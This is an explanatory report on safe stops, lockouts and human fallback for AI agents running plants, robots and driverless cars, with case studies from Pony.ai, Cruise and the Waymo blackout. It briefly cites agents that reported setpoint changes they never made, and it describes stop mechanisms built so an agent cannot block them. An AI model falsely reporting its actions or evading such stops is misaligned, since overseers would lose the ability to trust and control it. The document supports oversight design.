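The agent could reasonably keep control of part of the plant in some cases, such as when a valve has jammed and independent meters match everything the agent has reported. The caretaker can't judge whether this is such a case, and the agent shouldn't be trusted to judge itself, so the gateway should apply a fixed rule. If the agent's recent reports don't match the controllers' records, or if a person has pressed the lockout button, the agent loses all control. Otherwise it keeps only the tasks the owner listed beforehand. When only a caretaker is on site, the single lockout button removes the agent from control completely, and the engineer can give parts of the plant back to it later. A locked-out agent can still answer the engineer's questions, as long as the engineer checks the answers against the instruments.

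### Giving control back

Some of the automation on Air France 447 came back on its own. The flight directors, crossbars on the main display that show a pilot which way to steer, disappeared when the speed readings failed and then reappeared several times as conditions changed. The autopilot would have returned only if a pilot had pressed its button. The BEA, which investigated the crash, thinks that disappearing and reappearing made the crossbars more believable, since a pilot would assume they appeared only when they were valid. At one point they indicated nose-up while the other copilot was asking the one flying to descend. The BEA questions whether they should reappear automatically.

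For the same reason, the gateway should never restore the agent's control by itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a robot should resume only once the fault is resolved and its authority renewed, and that there should be a limit on automatic attempts to recover. Otherwise, an agent with an intermittent fault could repeatedly take control and drop it.

When the agent gets control back, its information about the plant may date from the lockout, so it could treat the closed outlet valve as a fault and open it. Before returning control, the engineer should delete any commands left in the queue and make the agent read the current settings from the controllers. The gateway can then display the agent's proposed commands for about half an hour without letting them through, so the engineer can check whether they make sense. The tracking rule applies in this direction too, so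 the agent's first command to a valve should start from the valve's present position.

The caretaker should not have the button that does this. The tank holds six hours of water, so there is usually time to wait for the engineer, and a tired person alone at night would be very tempted to press the button if the agent seemed to have recovered.

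## Safe-stop options and when stopping is dangerous

A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a system for a stated period without it causing harm. A safe stop is the action or automatic sequence that brings the system to that state. For example, an engineer can return control of a waterworks to the agent in the morning only if the plant has stayed safe overnight. Someone who doesn't understand a machine naturally wants to stop it, and this is often right. But some machines are most dangerous just after they stop, and many safe states last only a few hours.

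### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric gives the definitions. Each machine's risk assessment determines which category it needs.

| Category | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | The machine may coast, drop its load or fall over |
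| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then lose power | The motors and their controls have to keep working until it stops |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep their power | A later fault could set it moving again |

Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, since it needs only a switch that cuts the power. Category 1 is gentler because the motors slow the machine before losing power. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes a category 1 stop that cuts power to the motors after about one second. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, designers may use categories 0 and 1 to shut a machine down in an emergency but must keep category 2 for changes of operating mode. Category 2 leaves the power on, so holding the machine still depends on the same controls that may have just failed.

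The current international text dates from 2021. European standards bodies published its amendment in April 2025, and conflicting national standards must be withdrawn by April 2028, according to the Estonian Centre for Standardisation and Accreditation's *EVS-EN 60204-1* (2025).

### The red button

ISO 13850 (2015) sets out how an emergency stop should work. A single human action must trigger the stop, which overrides all other functions in every mode, except protective functions such as fire suppression and the release of trapped people. The machine then stays stopped until somebody deliberately resets the button, and the reset must not restart it.

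One clause requires the designer to make sure that a decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The designer therefore has to work out in advance what a stop will do, so that a frightened caretaker can press the button without thinking through the consequences first.

This is possible only if stopping is safe. The ISO standard does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Where it does apply, the stop must not create new hazards, and some equipment may have to keep running. For example, a magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal while a machine cuts it. If the magnet lost power while the metal was still spinning, the piece could fly off. The emergency-stop button can also start other actions, such as reversing a movement to free someone's hand.

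To be safe, the caretaker would have to consider the effects before pressing a button that cuts power to the whole waterworks, even though it would look like an emergency stop. The town needs water, and the controllers and meters need electricity to show whether it is clean.

### Robots, reactions and water

A robot that is balancing, bearing a load or touching someone may cause harm if it stops immediately. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no single response is safe in every situation, and that the right one may be to move to a lower-risk position, which depends on the task. For example, an arm holding a heavy casting over a workbench should lower it before losing power. The gripper also needs a spring that keeps it closed without electricity, in case there is no time to lower the casting.

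Humanoid robots are harder to stop safely because they stay upright by constantly adjusting their balance. RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a university project on this problem, points out that braking all the joints turns the robot into a standing pendulum that falls uncontrollably. A rigid robot 1.7 metres tall that is already leaning five degrees would hit the floor in about 1.2 seconds, assuming it topples like a uniform rod. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, a trade article by a supplier, warns that a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, may be more dangerous on a walking humanoid than whatever prompted it.

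One compromise is to let the robot give way slowly. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, the manual for a legged robot, describes an emergency button that makes every joint resist movement and ignore further commands. The company advises allowing about a metre for the robot to stop on flat ground, and more on a slope. The button is on the robot's back, so a bystander has to get within reach of the moving robot to press it. A safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026.

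A chemical reaction can continue after the machinery stops. Suppose a pump slowly adds one liquid to another in a cooled flask, and the two react and give off heat. A stirrer mixes them and carries the heat to the cold wall. If someone cuts power to the whole bench, the pump, stirrer and cooling all stop, but the liquid already in the flask keeps heating up. Cutting power to the stirrer alone may be worse, because the pump keeps adding liquid, which gathers in a layer without reacting. When the stirrer restarts, the whole layer can react at once. The safe stop is to turn off the pump and leave the stirrer and cooling running.

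At the waterworks, closing the outlet at three in the morning keeps the town's water clean for about six hours. By about nine, the storage tank is empty and the pressure in the pipes falls. Fire hydrants stop working, and dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes through cracks and contaminate the water.

### Two cars that stopped badly

In driving automation, the equivalent of a safe state is called the minimal risk condition. Two accidents in California show how a car can fail to reach it.

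On 28 October 2021, a Pony.ai robotaxi test car was driving itself in Fremont when its software shut down. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into a street sign on the median. Nobody was hurt. According to the company's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a diagnostic check had wrongly flagged a tiny rounding error as a mismatch in the car's location. The car's location estimate was correct, and the shutdown was the only source of danger.

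The check switched off the driving system as a safety response, but the car relied on that system for steering and braking. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 35 metres in two and a half seconds. Even an alert driver might not have helped, since the average takeover time in driving experiments is slightly longer than two and a half seconds. A failed check should start a stop and keep steering and braking available until the car is stationary. This would be something like a category 1 stop in IEC 60204-1, rather than the category 0 stop the car got, which cuts power immediately.

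Pony.ai corrected the rounding error that evening and updated all three affected cars the next day. Reuters' *Startup Pony.ai agrees to automated driving software recall* (2022) quotes the regulator calling this the first recall of an automated driving system. The remedy in NHTSA's recall report covers only the faulty check and mentions no change to what the car does when its driving system shuts down for a genuine reason.

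The second accident happened on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The pedestrian landed in the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and was trying to pull over out of traffic. The state revoked the company's permit after claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging.

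Pulling over is usually a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, but it was disastrous here because the car's software had not recognized that someone was underneath it. A machine's model of its surroundings is especially likely to be wrong after a collision, so the machine should stay still until a person has looked. Emergency stop buttons follow the same principle by keeping a machine stopped until somebody resets it.

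Even that rule has exceptions, since a car that stays where it is may be on a railway line. California rules that took effect in April 2026 require companies to report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. The report must include how long the car was there and whether it was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle. Many cars can stop in the road at once, as robotaxis did during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

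The same rules require manufacturers to describe how the driving system reaches a minimal risk condition, and how a driverless vehicle comes to a controlled stop when a failure prevents the system from reaching that condition, as happened to Pony.ai's car. The owner of an agent-run plant should be able to describe the same two ways of stopping for the plant.

### The time test

A plant can rely on a person to stop it only if the person can do so in time. The whole response has to fit inside the process safety time:

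detection + arrival + understanding + action + plant response < process safety time

Response time runs from the failure until the plant has responded, so it includes any delay before the alarm and any delay after a person turns the valve.

In a hypothetical self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. One night, an agent is running the heat-producing reaction described above at 50 °C when the cooling fails. If the mixture reaches 80 °C, it will boil over and release a toxic vapour. The only person in the building is a security guard with no training in chemistry.

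| Step | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The temperature rises enough to set off the alarm | 1 |
| Arrival | The guard walks over from the gatehouse | 4 |
| Understanding | The guard reads the screen | 2 |
| Action | The guard stops the feed pump and turns on the emergency cooling | 1 |
| Plant response | The emergency cooling takes effect and the temperature stops rising | 3 |
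| Total | | 11 |

The process safety time is 10 minutes, so the guard is a minute too late even if everything goes to plan. The laboratory therefore needs an automatic stop. A simple controller can shut off the feed and turn on the emergency cooling as soon as the alarm sounds. Detection takes 1 minute and the plant takes 3 to respond, which leaves 6 minutes to spare.

The 10 minutes come from a calculation that is easy to get wrong. Suppose the mixture starts to warm by 1.26 °C a minute. At that rate, a rise of 30 °C would take about 24 minutes, and the guard would seem to have plenty of time. But reactions speed up as they get hotter. If this one doubles its rate of warming with every 10 °C, and the calculation ignores lost heat and used-up chemicals, the time is:

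10 ÷ (1.26 × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−30 ÷ 10)) ≈ 11.45 × 0.875 ≈ 10 minutes

Most of the danger therefore comes at the end. When the guard acts after eight minutes, the temperature is about 67 °C and would reach the 80 °C limit in another two minutes. If the screen showed the temperature and the limit but not the time left, 67 °C could look safe enough for the guard to wait.

The laboratory would still need the automatic stop if the owner moved the guard's desk closer. Cutting the walk to two minutes would bring the average total to 9 minutes, which passes the test with a minute to spare, but some guards will be much slower. If the guard's part of the response now averages 5 minutes and has the same log-normal shape as the takeover times calculated earlier, one guard in a hundred will need more than 13 minutes. Adding detection and plant response brings that total to about 17 minutes.

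The waterworks passes the test, but with less time to spare than the earlier example suggested. In that example, dirty water reached the storage tank in 20 minutes, and the slowest caretaker in a hundred took 16 minutes after the alarm to close the outlet. If the turbidity meter takes 2 minutes to detect the change, the margin falls from 4 minutes to 2.

### Hold, reduce, park or shut down

A plant can usually do more than run or stop. Four options are enough for most purposes: holding the present settings, reducing output, parking in a state that allows a quick restart, and shutting down completely. Each option needs a label that states its consequence and how long it stays safe.

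On the night of the muddy river, the labels at 02:50 might be:

| Choice | What it does | Consequence | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps every pump and dose as it is | Dirty water reaches the town's tank | 20 minutes |
| Reduce | Halves the flow through the works | Each litre gets up to twice as much coagulant, which may be enough to clear the water | 12 hours if the water clears, otherwise 20 minutes or a little more |
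| Park | Closes the outlet and stops the river pumps, but keeps the controllers and meters on | The town lives on stored water, and the works can restart in half an hour | 5 to 6 hours |
| Shut down | Stops everything and drains the filters | The town lives on stored water, but a restart takes 8 hours | 5 to 6 hours, after which the town runs dry |

Halving the flow is effective because the dosing pump, which is already at its maximum, then adds the same amount of coagulant to half as much water. The works then supplies 100 cubic metres an hour while the town draws 200, so the 1,200 cubic metres in the tank cover the shortfall for 12 hours.

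The estimate is a range of 5 to 6 hours because demand may rise at breakfast. If it rises from 200 to 300 cubic metres an hour at six in the morning, the tank will be empty by about eight, which is the 5-hour estimate. The screen should show the caretaker the shorter time, since someone planning around 6 hours could be an hour too late.

A state is safe enough for the caretaker only if it lasts until someone qualified arrives. If the engineer lives two hours away, a 20-minute hold is too short. Reducing the flow could be the best choice, but someone has to judge whether the water is clearing. A complete shutdown would do the most harm, although it sounds the most cautious, because the town would have no water for two or three hours even if the restart began immediately. That leaves parking, so the caretaker's screen should offer only that option, worded as "Close the outlet valve". The engineer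 on the phone can see all four options.

The answer would be different in the laboratory, where holding would keep the feed pump running and a complete shutdown would stop the stirrer. The automatic stop is a form of parking, with the feed off and the stirring and emergency cooling on. The label should include how long the cooling water will last and a warning to leave the stirrer running.

If nobody answers the alarm at the waterworks, the controllers should bring the plant to a safe stop automatically. This requires a motorised valve, because a manual one needs someone there to turn it.

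### A stop that does not pass through the agent

Many computer systems rely on the software to stop itself when the user asks. This is a poor arrangement for an agent running a plant, because a person is most likely to press the stop button when the agent is malfunctioning. The agent might not receive the request, or might report a stop it never carried out, just as Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes they never made.

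The stop button should therefore connect to the basic controllers or the safety instrumented system, and the agent should have no way to block it. Chemical plants already work this way. According to *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, their safety systems respond to physical conditions such as pressure and temperature. Once triggered, these systems make a unit safe or stable within a few seconds to a few tens of seconds, without AI. The essay also cites a 35-day field test by Yokogawa and JSR in which AI controlled part of a chemical plant while separate systems remained responsible for emergency shutdowns. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 ISO technical report that covers the same approach, with non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

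Designers can easily make a stop depend on the agent by accident. A separate stop button may send its signal over the agent's network, or the automatic stop may use the same faulty thermometer as the agent. A good test is to disconnect the agent, its network and its power supply during a drill, then press the button and measure what the plant does.

Even a reliable way to stop an AI model doesn't stop the machinery. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop the output of any model in OpenAI's research computing within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The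 delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system rejects all such requests by default.

This design is sensible for research computing, where a model usually does no further harm once it stops producing output. But if a similar system halted the agent at the waterworks, the pumps would keep running at their last settings, and dirty water would still flow to the town. Commands already queued could still open a valve. A wheeled robot moving at one metre a second could travel 35 metres before the halt took effect, and further if its motors kept following the last command.

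In a laboratory, refusing an agent's next request to the model may not stop an experiment that is already under way. The agents at the Advanced Light Source, for example, write scripts for multi-stage procedures and then run them, and a running script may not need to call the model again. A self-driving laboratory therefore needs a stop that reaches the running script, the robots and the heaters as well as the model.

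Refusing output by default can also cause the failure it is meant to prevent. If a plant needs the agent's commands to stay stable, a halt triggered by a fault in the halting system would leave it without control, much as a faulty check left Pony.ai's car without a driver. The gateway should therefore block the agent's commands first, while the controllers bring the plant to a safe state. The model can be halted afterwards, when nothing in the plant depends on it.

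### Should a person be the fallback at all?

If an automatic stop is faster than a person and avoids the risk of panic, it may seem better to design agents that always reach a safe state without human help. In the laboratory, for example, no untrained person could respond in time. Sharma and Pursiainen make a similar case for electricity grids, where some corrections have to happen within milliseconds. Garmin Autoland and cars that stop when their drivers don't respond already work without human help.

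As Bainbridge warned, the human fallback may also get worse as people's skills fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the same argument to AI oversight and concludes that organisations should preserve people's skill and practice. A sceptic could instead conclude that designers should build plants that don't need the skill.

That conclusion is weak because an automatic stop handles only the first part of an emergency. The parked waterworks is safe for five or six hours, and then somebody has to run it. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* proposes a demanding test of whether an organisation could operate for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. To last 72 hours on stored water alone, the town would need 14,400 cubic metres, or twelve tanks instead of one. Keeping people who can run the works on its basic controllers is probably cheaper.

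The essay distinguishes a real fallback from one that exists only in documents. With a real fallback, the owner has defined when the AI should be switched off or limited to giving advice, and the operators on shift have permission to do this without waiting for a distant AI team. The organisation also sets a target for regaining control, such as a stable plant within 30 minutes, and tests it in drills. In the essay's hypothetical example, a distillation team expects to stabilise its column in 15 to 30 minutes but finds that it needs considerably longer. This shows what a drill might reveal, but it is not evidence of how real teams perform. The essay also does not estimate the cost of regular drills.

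Owners may not pay for safe-stop options voluntarily. *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* argues for legal requirements, because the owner or developer keeps most of the profit from running an AI system while the rest of society bears much of the losses from a catastrophe. It defines a safe fallback as a plan for switching off a particular AI system quickly without badly damaging the task it was doing. This definition suits the waterworks, where the task has to continue after the agent is switched off.

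Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not ban full automation. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, though it is debatable whether an agent that doses coagulant counts as a safety component. Where the article applies, overseers must be able, as appropriate, to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Sharma and Pursiainen add that oversight measures can include built-in limits that the system cannot override. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as critical infrastructure, so owners need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

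The article's wording requires more than a halt. If a stop button froze the agent while the dosing pump kept running, it would interrupt the AI system without bringing the works to a safe state. An owner who takes the requirement seriously has to design the stop for the plant as well as the software.

How much a plant needs people depends mostly on how long its safe state lasts. A machine tool can stand idle for a week with its power off, so an automatic stop is enough and a person is needed only to restart it. The laboratory's parked reaction is safe only while the cooling water lasts, so a chemist has to arrive before it runs out. The waterworks needs a person who can run it to arrive within hours. In each case the automation should handle the first minutes on its own, and the people who take over later should be trained and have practised recently. In between, the caretaker or guard can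 help by closing a valve, looking into a tank or telephoning, but neither should be the plant's only protection.

The hardest case is a plant that would become unsafe without its agent before any qualified person could take over. The owner has to add storage, stronger basic controllers or an independent automatic stop before letting an agent run such a plant, because more training for the caretaker or a better screen won't solve the problem.

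## Takeover by emergency responders, with remote help

Unlike the caretaker, a firefighter who finds a driverless car in the way often has to move a machine that has already stopped. The car's controls may not respond, in which case the firefighter has to telephone an operations centre and have someone there release them.

### At the roadside

The *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is written for trained responders and gives the procedure for the company's Jaguar cars. Responders first need to work out whether the car might drive off. It will not drive itself if an airbag has gone off, a door is open, the car is in Park or the parking brake is on. A red "P" on the gear selector shows that the car is in Park, but the responder has to go to the driver's side to see it. The hazard lights are less useful because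 they flash when the parking brake is on, but also when the car has pulled over or been stationary for a long time, and in those cases it may still move.

Opening a door is the only one of the four that a responder can easily do alone, because the gear selector and parking brake can't be operated by hand while the car is in autonomous mode. It is a good safe stop because it requires no diagnosis or phone call. If the doors are locked, Waymo's staff can unlock them remotely, or the responder can break a window. One door then has to stay open until the car is off, because shutting it, for example to let a fire engine pass, removes the protection.

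The responder needs Waymo's permission to drive the car away. They can request it by calling a hotline, scanning a QR code on either front side window that leads to the same hotline, or using buttons on the steering wheel that prompt Waymo's staff to call the car. A responder who phones must give their name and agency, the car's number and licence plate, and any available location information. Staff may ask for proof of identity before authorising manual mode. According to the guide, responders can check that the car is in manual mode by trying the gears or the start button, which do nothing until it is.

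Three Waymo teams may be involved. Remote assistance staff help the cars, event response staff talk to responders and confirm that a car will stay stopped, and roadside crews drive out to move it. A remote helper who answers at once may still be unable to move a damaged car, and a roadside crew can be delayed by traffic.

If nobody at Waymo can be reached, the guide tells responders to move the car by whatever means are appropriate, although this will probably damage its sensors. A fire engine may be able to push a car aside, but an ambulance crew with a patient on board has fewer options. Cutting the car's 12-volt supply keeps it from driving off, but the car needs that supply to shift out of Park, so a responder who cuts the cables first may make the car much harder to move.

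Anyone can stop the car, but only someone Waymo has approved can drive it. Similarly, the caretaker at the waterworks can lock the agent out, but only the engineer can let it back in. Waymo's restriction is a sensible precaution against theft, but it means a paramedic may have to make a phone call before the road is clear.

Responders also have to know the procedure. Culver City Police Department (2024) told its officers that the Waymo guidebook was in the watch commander's office, where an officer standing in the road can't easily consult it. The procedure also varies by company. Zoox (2025) has its own hotline and instructions for switching off autonomous mode.

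Waymo (2024) reports that it had trained more than 15,000 responders by December 2024, and its responder page now gives a figure of more than 35,000 at over 150 agencies. On 18 December 2025, the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA, 2025) announced an online course made with Waymo. People who finish it can take a quiz and download a certificate (IoT M2M Council, *Waymo helps first responders deal with self-driving cars*). Passing the quiz shows that someone knew the steps at the time, but it is weaker evidence that they will remember them at a fire a year later, because stress impairs recall.

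CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) quotes Waymo's announcement that an outside testing company, TÜV SÜD, had validated its first responder programme against industry best practice. A year later, traffic lights in San Francisco went out.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and Waymo eventually suspended its service. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's responders dealt with at least two of those cars.

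At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Phoning the company did not work well either. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to the California State Assembly's paper for a hearing in June 2026. SFCTA mentions a response that took almost an hour, which is probably the same call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

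According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a check from a person before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but the requests came in a spike and staff fell behind, so some cars stood waiting for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

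At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge had also slowed its answers on the responder hotline. The blackout stopped the cars, which then tied up the help that responders needed to move them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several things that were supposed to back each other up.

Waymo apologised and began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also gave hotline dispatchers more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At the hearing it declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet, or when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, the city cannot judge whether the next outage would go better.

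SFCTA counts more than 1,500 stalled cars, while the Assembly paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The count of stops is more plausible, because one car can stop several times and 1,500 cars would be a third of the fleet Waymo had nationwide eleven months later. The Assembly paper also says that the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot. That can't be true of all of them if people had to retrieve cars 63 times, but it may be true of most, since 63 is 4 percent of 1,593.

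Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. That may well explain the traffic in general, but it doesn't explain a robotaxi standing in front of a fire crew.

In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority had already asked a state regulator to reject Waymo's plan to operate commercially across the city. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that blocked lanes for minutes to hours.

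### Why help sized for ordinary days fails

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. A company has 800 cars in a city and 10 remote helpers. On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every two hours on average, and each request takes a helper one minute. That makes 400 requests an hour, and the helpers can handle 600. If requests and handling times vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three seconds, so the company has plenty of staff for an ordinary day.

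Then the lights go out, and each moving car needs help every 20 minutes. The 800 cars now generate 2,400 requests an hour, four times what the helpers can handle, and the queue grows. A car that is waiting makes no new requests, so the queue eventually levels off, at the point where the cars still moving generate exactly as many requests as the helpers can answer:

moving cars × 3 requests an hour = 600, so moving cars = 200

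The other 600 cars are stuck, and each waits about an hour. Before that, the number stuck after *t* hours is roughly:

stuck cars = 600 × (1 − e^(−3*t*))

After ten minutes, about 236 cars are stopped in the road, and the next to arrive will wait about 24 minutes. A manager who needs half an hour to notice the problem and call in more staff will be too late to prevent the jam.

| | Ordinary day, 10 helpers | Blackout, 10 helpers | Blackout, 20 helpers |
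|---|---|---|---|
| Requests an hour if every car is moving | 400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Requests the helpers can handle in an hour | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Cars stopped for help once the queue settles | 7 | 600 | 400 |
| Time each car is stopped | About 1 minute | About 1 hour | About 20 minutes |

In the example, doubling the staff would still leave half the fleet stuck. Clearing the queue would take more than 40 helpers, most of whom would be idle on an ordinary day. Waymo's main change, which reduces the number of requests, is therefore a better remedy than hiring, although requests in the example would have to fall by more than three quarters. But better information about power cuts would not help with other events that make every car need help at once, such as an earthquake or a faulty software update.

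Keeping the responder hotline fast takes far fewer staff. If firefighters join the same queue as the cars, they may wait an hour. If their calls go to the front, the next free helper can answer, and one of the ten becomes free about every six seconds, even during the blackout. Dispatchers made only 31 calls about the real event, so a few people reserved for the hotline could probably have answered nearly all of them promptly.

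Even after someone answers the call, a car may stay in the road until a crew retrieves it. Suppose the company has ten roadside crews and each retrieval takes 45 minutes. If 63 cars need a crew at once, some crews have to make seven trips, and the last car leaves after more than five hours.

The same weakness affects the waterworks, where the caretaker's instructions end with a call to the duty engineer. Heavy rain muddies a whole river, and one engineer may cover every works along it. If each works needs an hour of attention and can stay parked for five hours, the engineer can help five of them in time, but the sixth town's tank will run dry just as its turn comes. An owner with several sites has to check that a parked plant stays safe long enough for the engineer to help it on the worst night, not just an average one.

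### What California now requires

California had already passed a law on these problems, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024. It requires driverless-car companies to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency responders and to let a remote human operator immobilise a car. Certain cars must also have a two-way voice link. Responders can move a car or have it moved as they direct, and they can send a company an emergency geofencing message, an electronic notice to keep its cars out of an area.

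The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The company must now have enough staff to answer the emergency line within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on public roads. The person who answers must have situation awareness of the car, which rules out a call centre that can only take a message. Responders near a car must also be able to reach such a person through its voice link within 30 seconds. The voice link is probably better for them, because they shouldn't have to read out a licence plate to identify the car.

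The DMV distinguishes remote drivers, who steer or brake a car from a distance, from remote assistants, who only advise it or give it a new goal. Both must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow a responder's instructions. They may work abroad, since the DMV accepts foreign driving licences. Limits on working hours apply to remote drivers of heavy trucks but not to those of ordinary robotaxis, so a tired driver could be handling requests during the next blackout.

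Official descriptions of manual control differ slightly. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the rules require access to manual override systems. The Assembly paper describes instructions and remote help for using an override where a car has one. A firefighter would want to know which is right, because the car may not have an override.

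The rule on emergency zones gives a company two minutes from receiving the message to direct its cars to leave. The cars must then leave, and no others may enter, but the two-minute limit doesn't apply to their departure. A car stuck in traffic or waiting for a remote helper could receive the direction on time and still be there half an hour later. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that the department changed its draft to match the 2024 law after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law did.

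When a car is immobilised, the company must report how long it was stopped, what the company tried before someone moved it by hand, whether the car interfered with an emergency scene, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. Before this rule, the DMV learned of such incidents only from social media and the news.

However, the rule covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive, in person or remotely. Companies don't have to report a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes until a remote assistant tells it to proceed. If the same blackout happened today, the company would have to report the 63 or so retrievals but could leave out most of the 1,593 stops.

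Police can now also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The Assembly paper says this power began on 1 January 2026, while Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, gives 1 July. The company normally has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer judged the driving dangerous. The rules set no penalty for the violation itself, but the DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, as it did with Cruise.

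### The federal warning and Texas

In a letter dated 8 July 2026, a week after California's emergency rules took effect, the federal road safety regulator told every developer of driverless systems that there was a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The regulator called a car that cannot deal safely with responders "a danger to the general public" and rejected the argument that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

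The letter told developers to expect meetings by the end of the month to present their solutions. It is a warning backed by NHTSA's existing power to order recalls, and it contains no test that a car must pass. A test may come later, since NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency has begun work on national performance standards for automated vehicles and on new safety guidance.

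Texas relies mainly on documents. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, a company needs state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. It must also give the Department of Public Safety a plan that explains how responders can reach the company's support staff, tell whether the automation is engaged and get the vehicle off the road. The department publishes Waymo's guide on its website. Such a plan is necessary, but a responder who follows clear instructions can still spend 53 minutes on hold.

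### When the car loses sight of the officer

The quickest way for a police officer to take charge of a car is to hold up a hand, which needs no telephone and which every human driver understands. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one of which concerned how its cars respond to such signals. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at a junction, something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals and says each recall appears to cover all 4,488 of the company's vehicles.

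If that description is right, the car followed the officer's instruction only while it could see the officer. A signal to stop should hold, like an emergency stop, until the officer waves the car on or a remote helper confirms that the officer has gone. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan raises the harder question of what a car should do when the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. The cautious answer would be to stop for anyone and drive on only for someone the car can identify. But that would also let any prankster stop a robotaxi, as activists did in 2023 by putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets.

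Waymo finished updating its software for hand signals on 6 November, before it filed the recall, but this does not prove that the update fixed the problem. The week before, NHTSA had opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and most of those violations came after the company said it had deployed a remedy.

The other recall had no permanent fix yet. Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, without a collision or injury. In a separate incident, one drove briefly onto the shoulder to pass police who were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. California barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. For now, officers closing a freeway don't have to worry about a Waymo car ignoring the roadblock.

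### A channel or a result

These rules differ in how much they reveal about whether a responder can succeed.

| Requirement | What it checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Responder plan, in California and Texas | That instructions exist | Nobody at the scene has read them |
| Manual override in California | That responders have access to any override fitted | The responder can't find it or work it |
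| 30-second answer | How fast a suitable helper picks up | The helper can't move the car |
| Two-minute zone message | How fast the company directs its cars to leave | The cars can't get out |
| Immobilisation report | How long a car blocked a lane before someone drove it | Most long stops never count |
| Noncompliance notice | Whether a car broke a traffic law | The notice has no set penalty |

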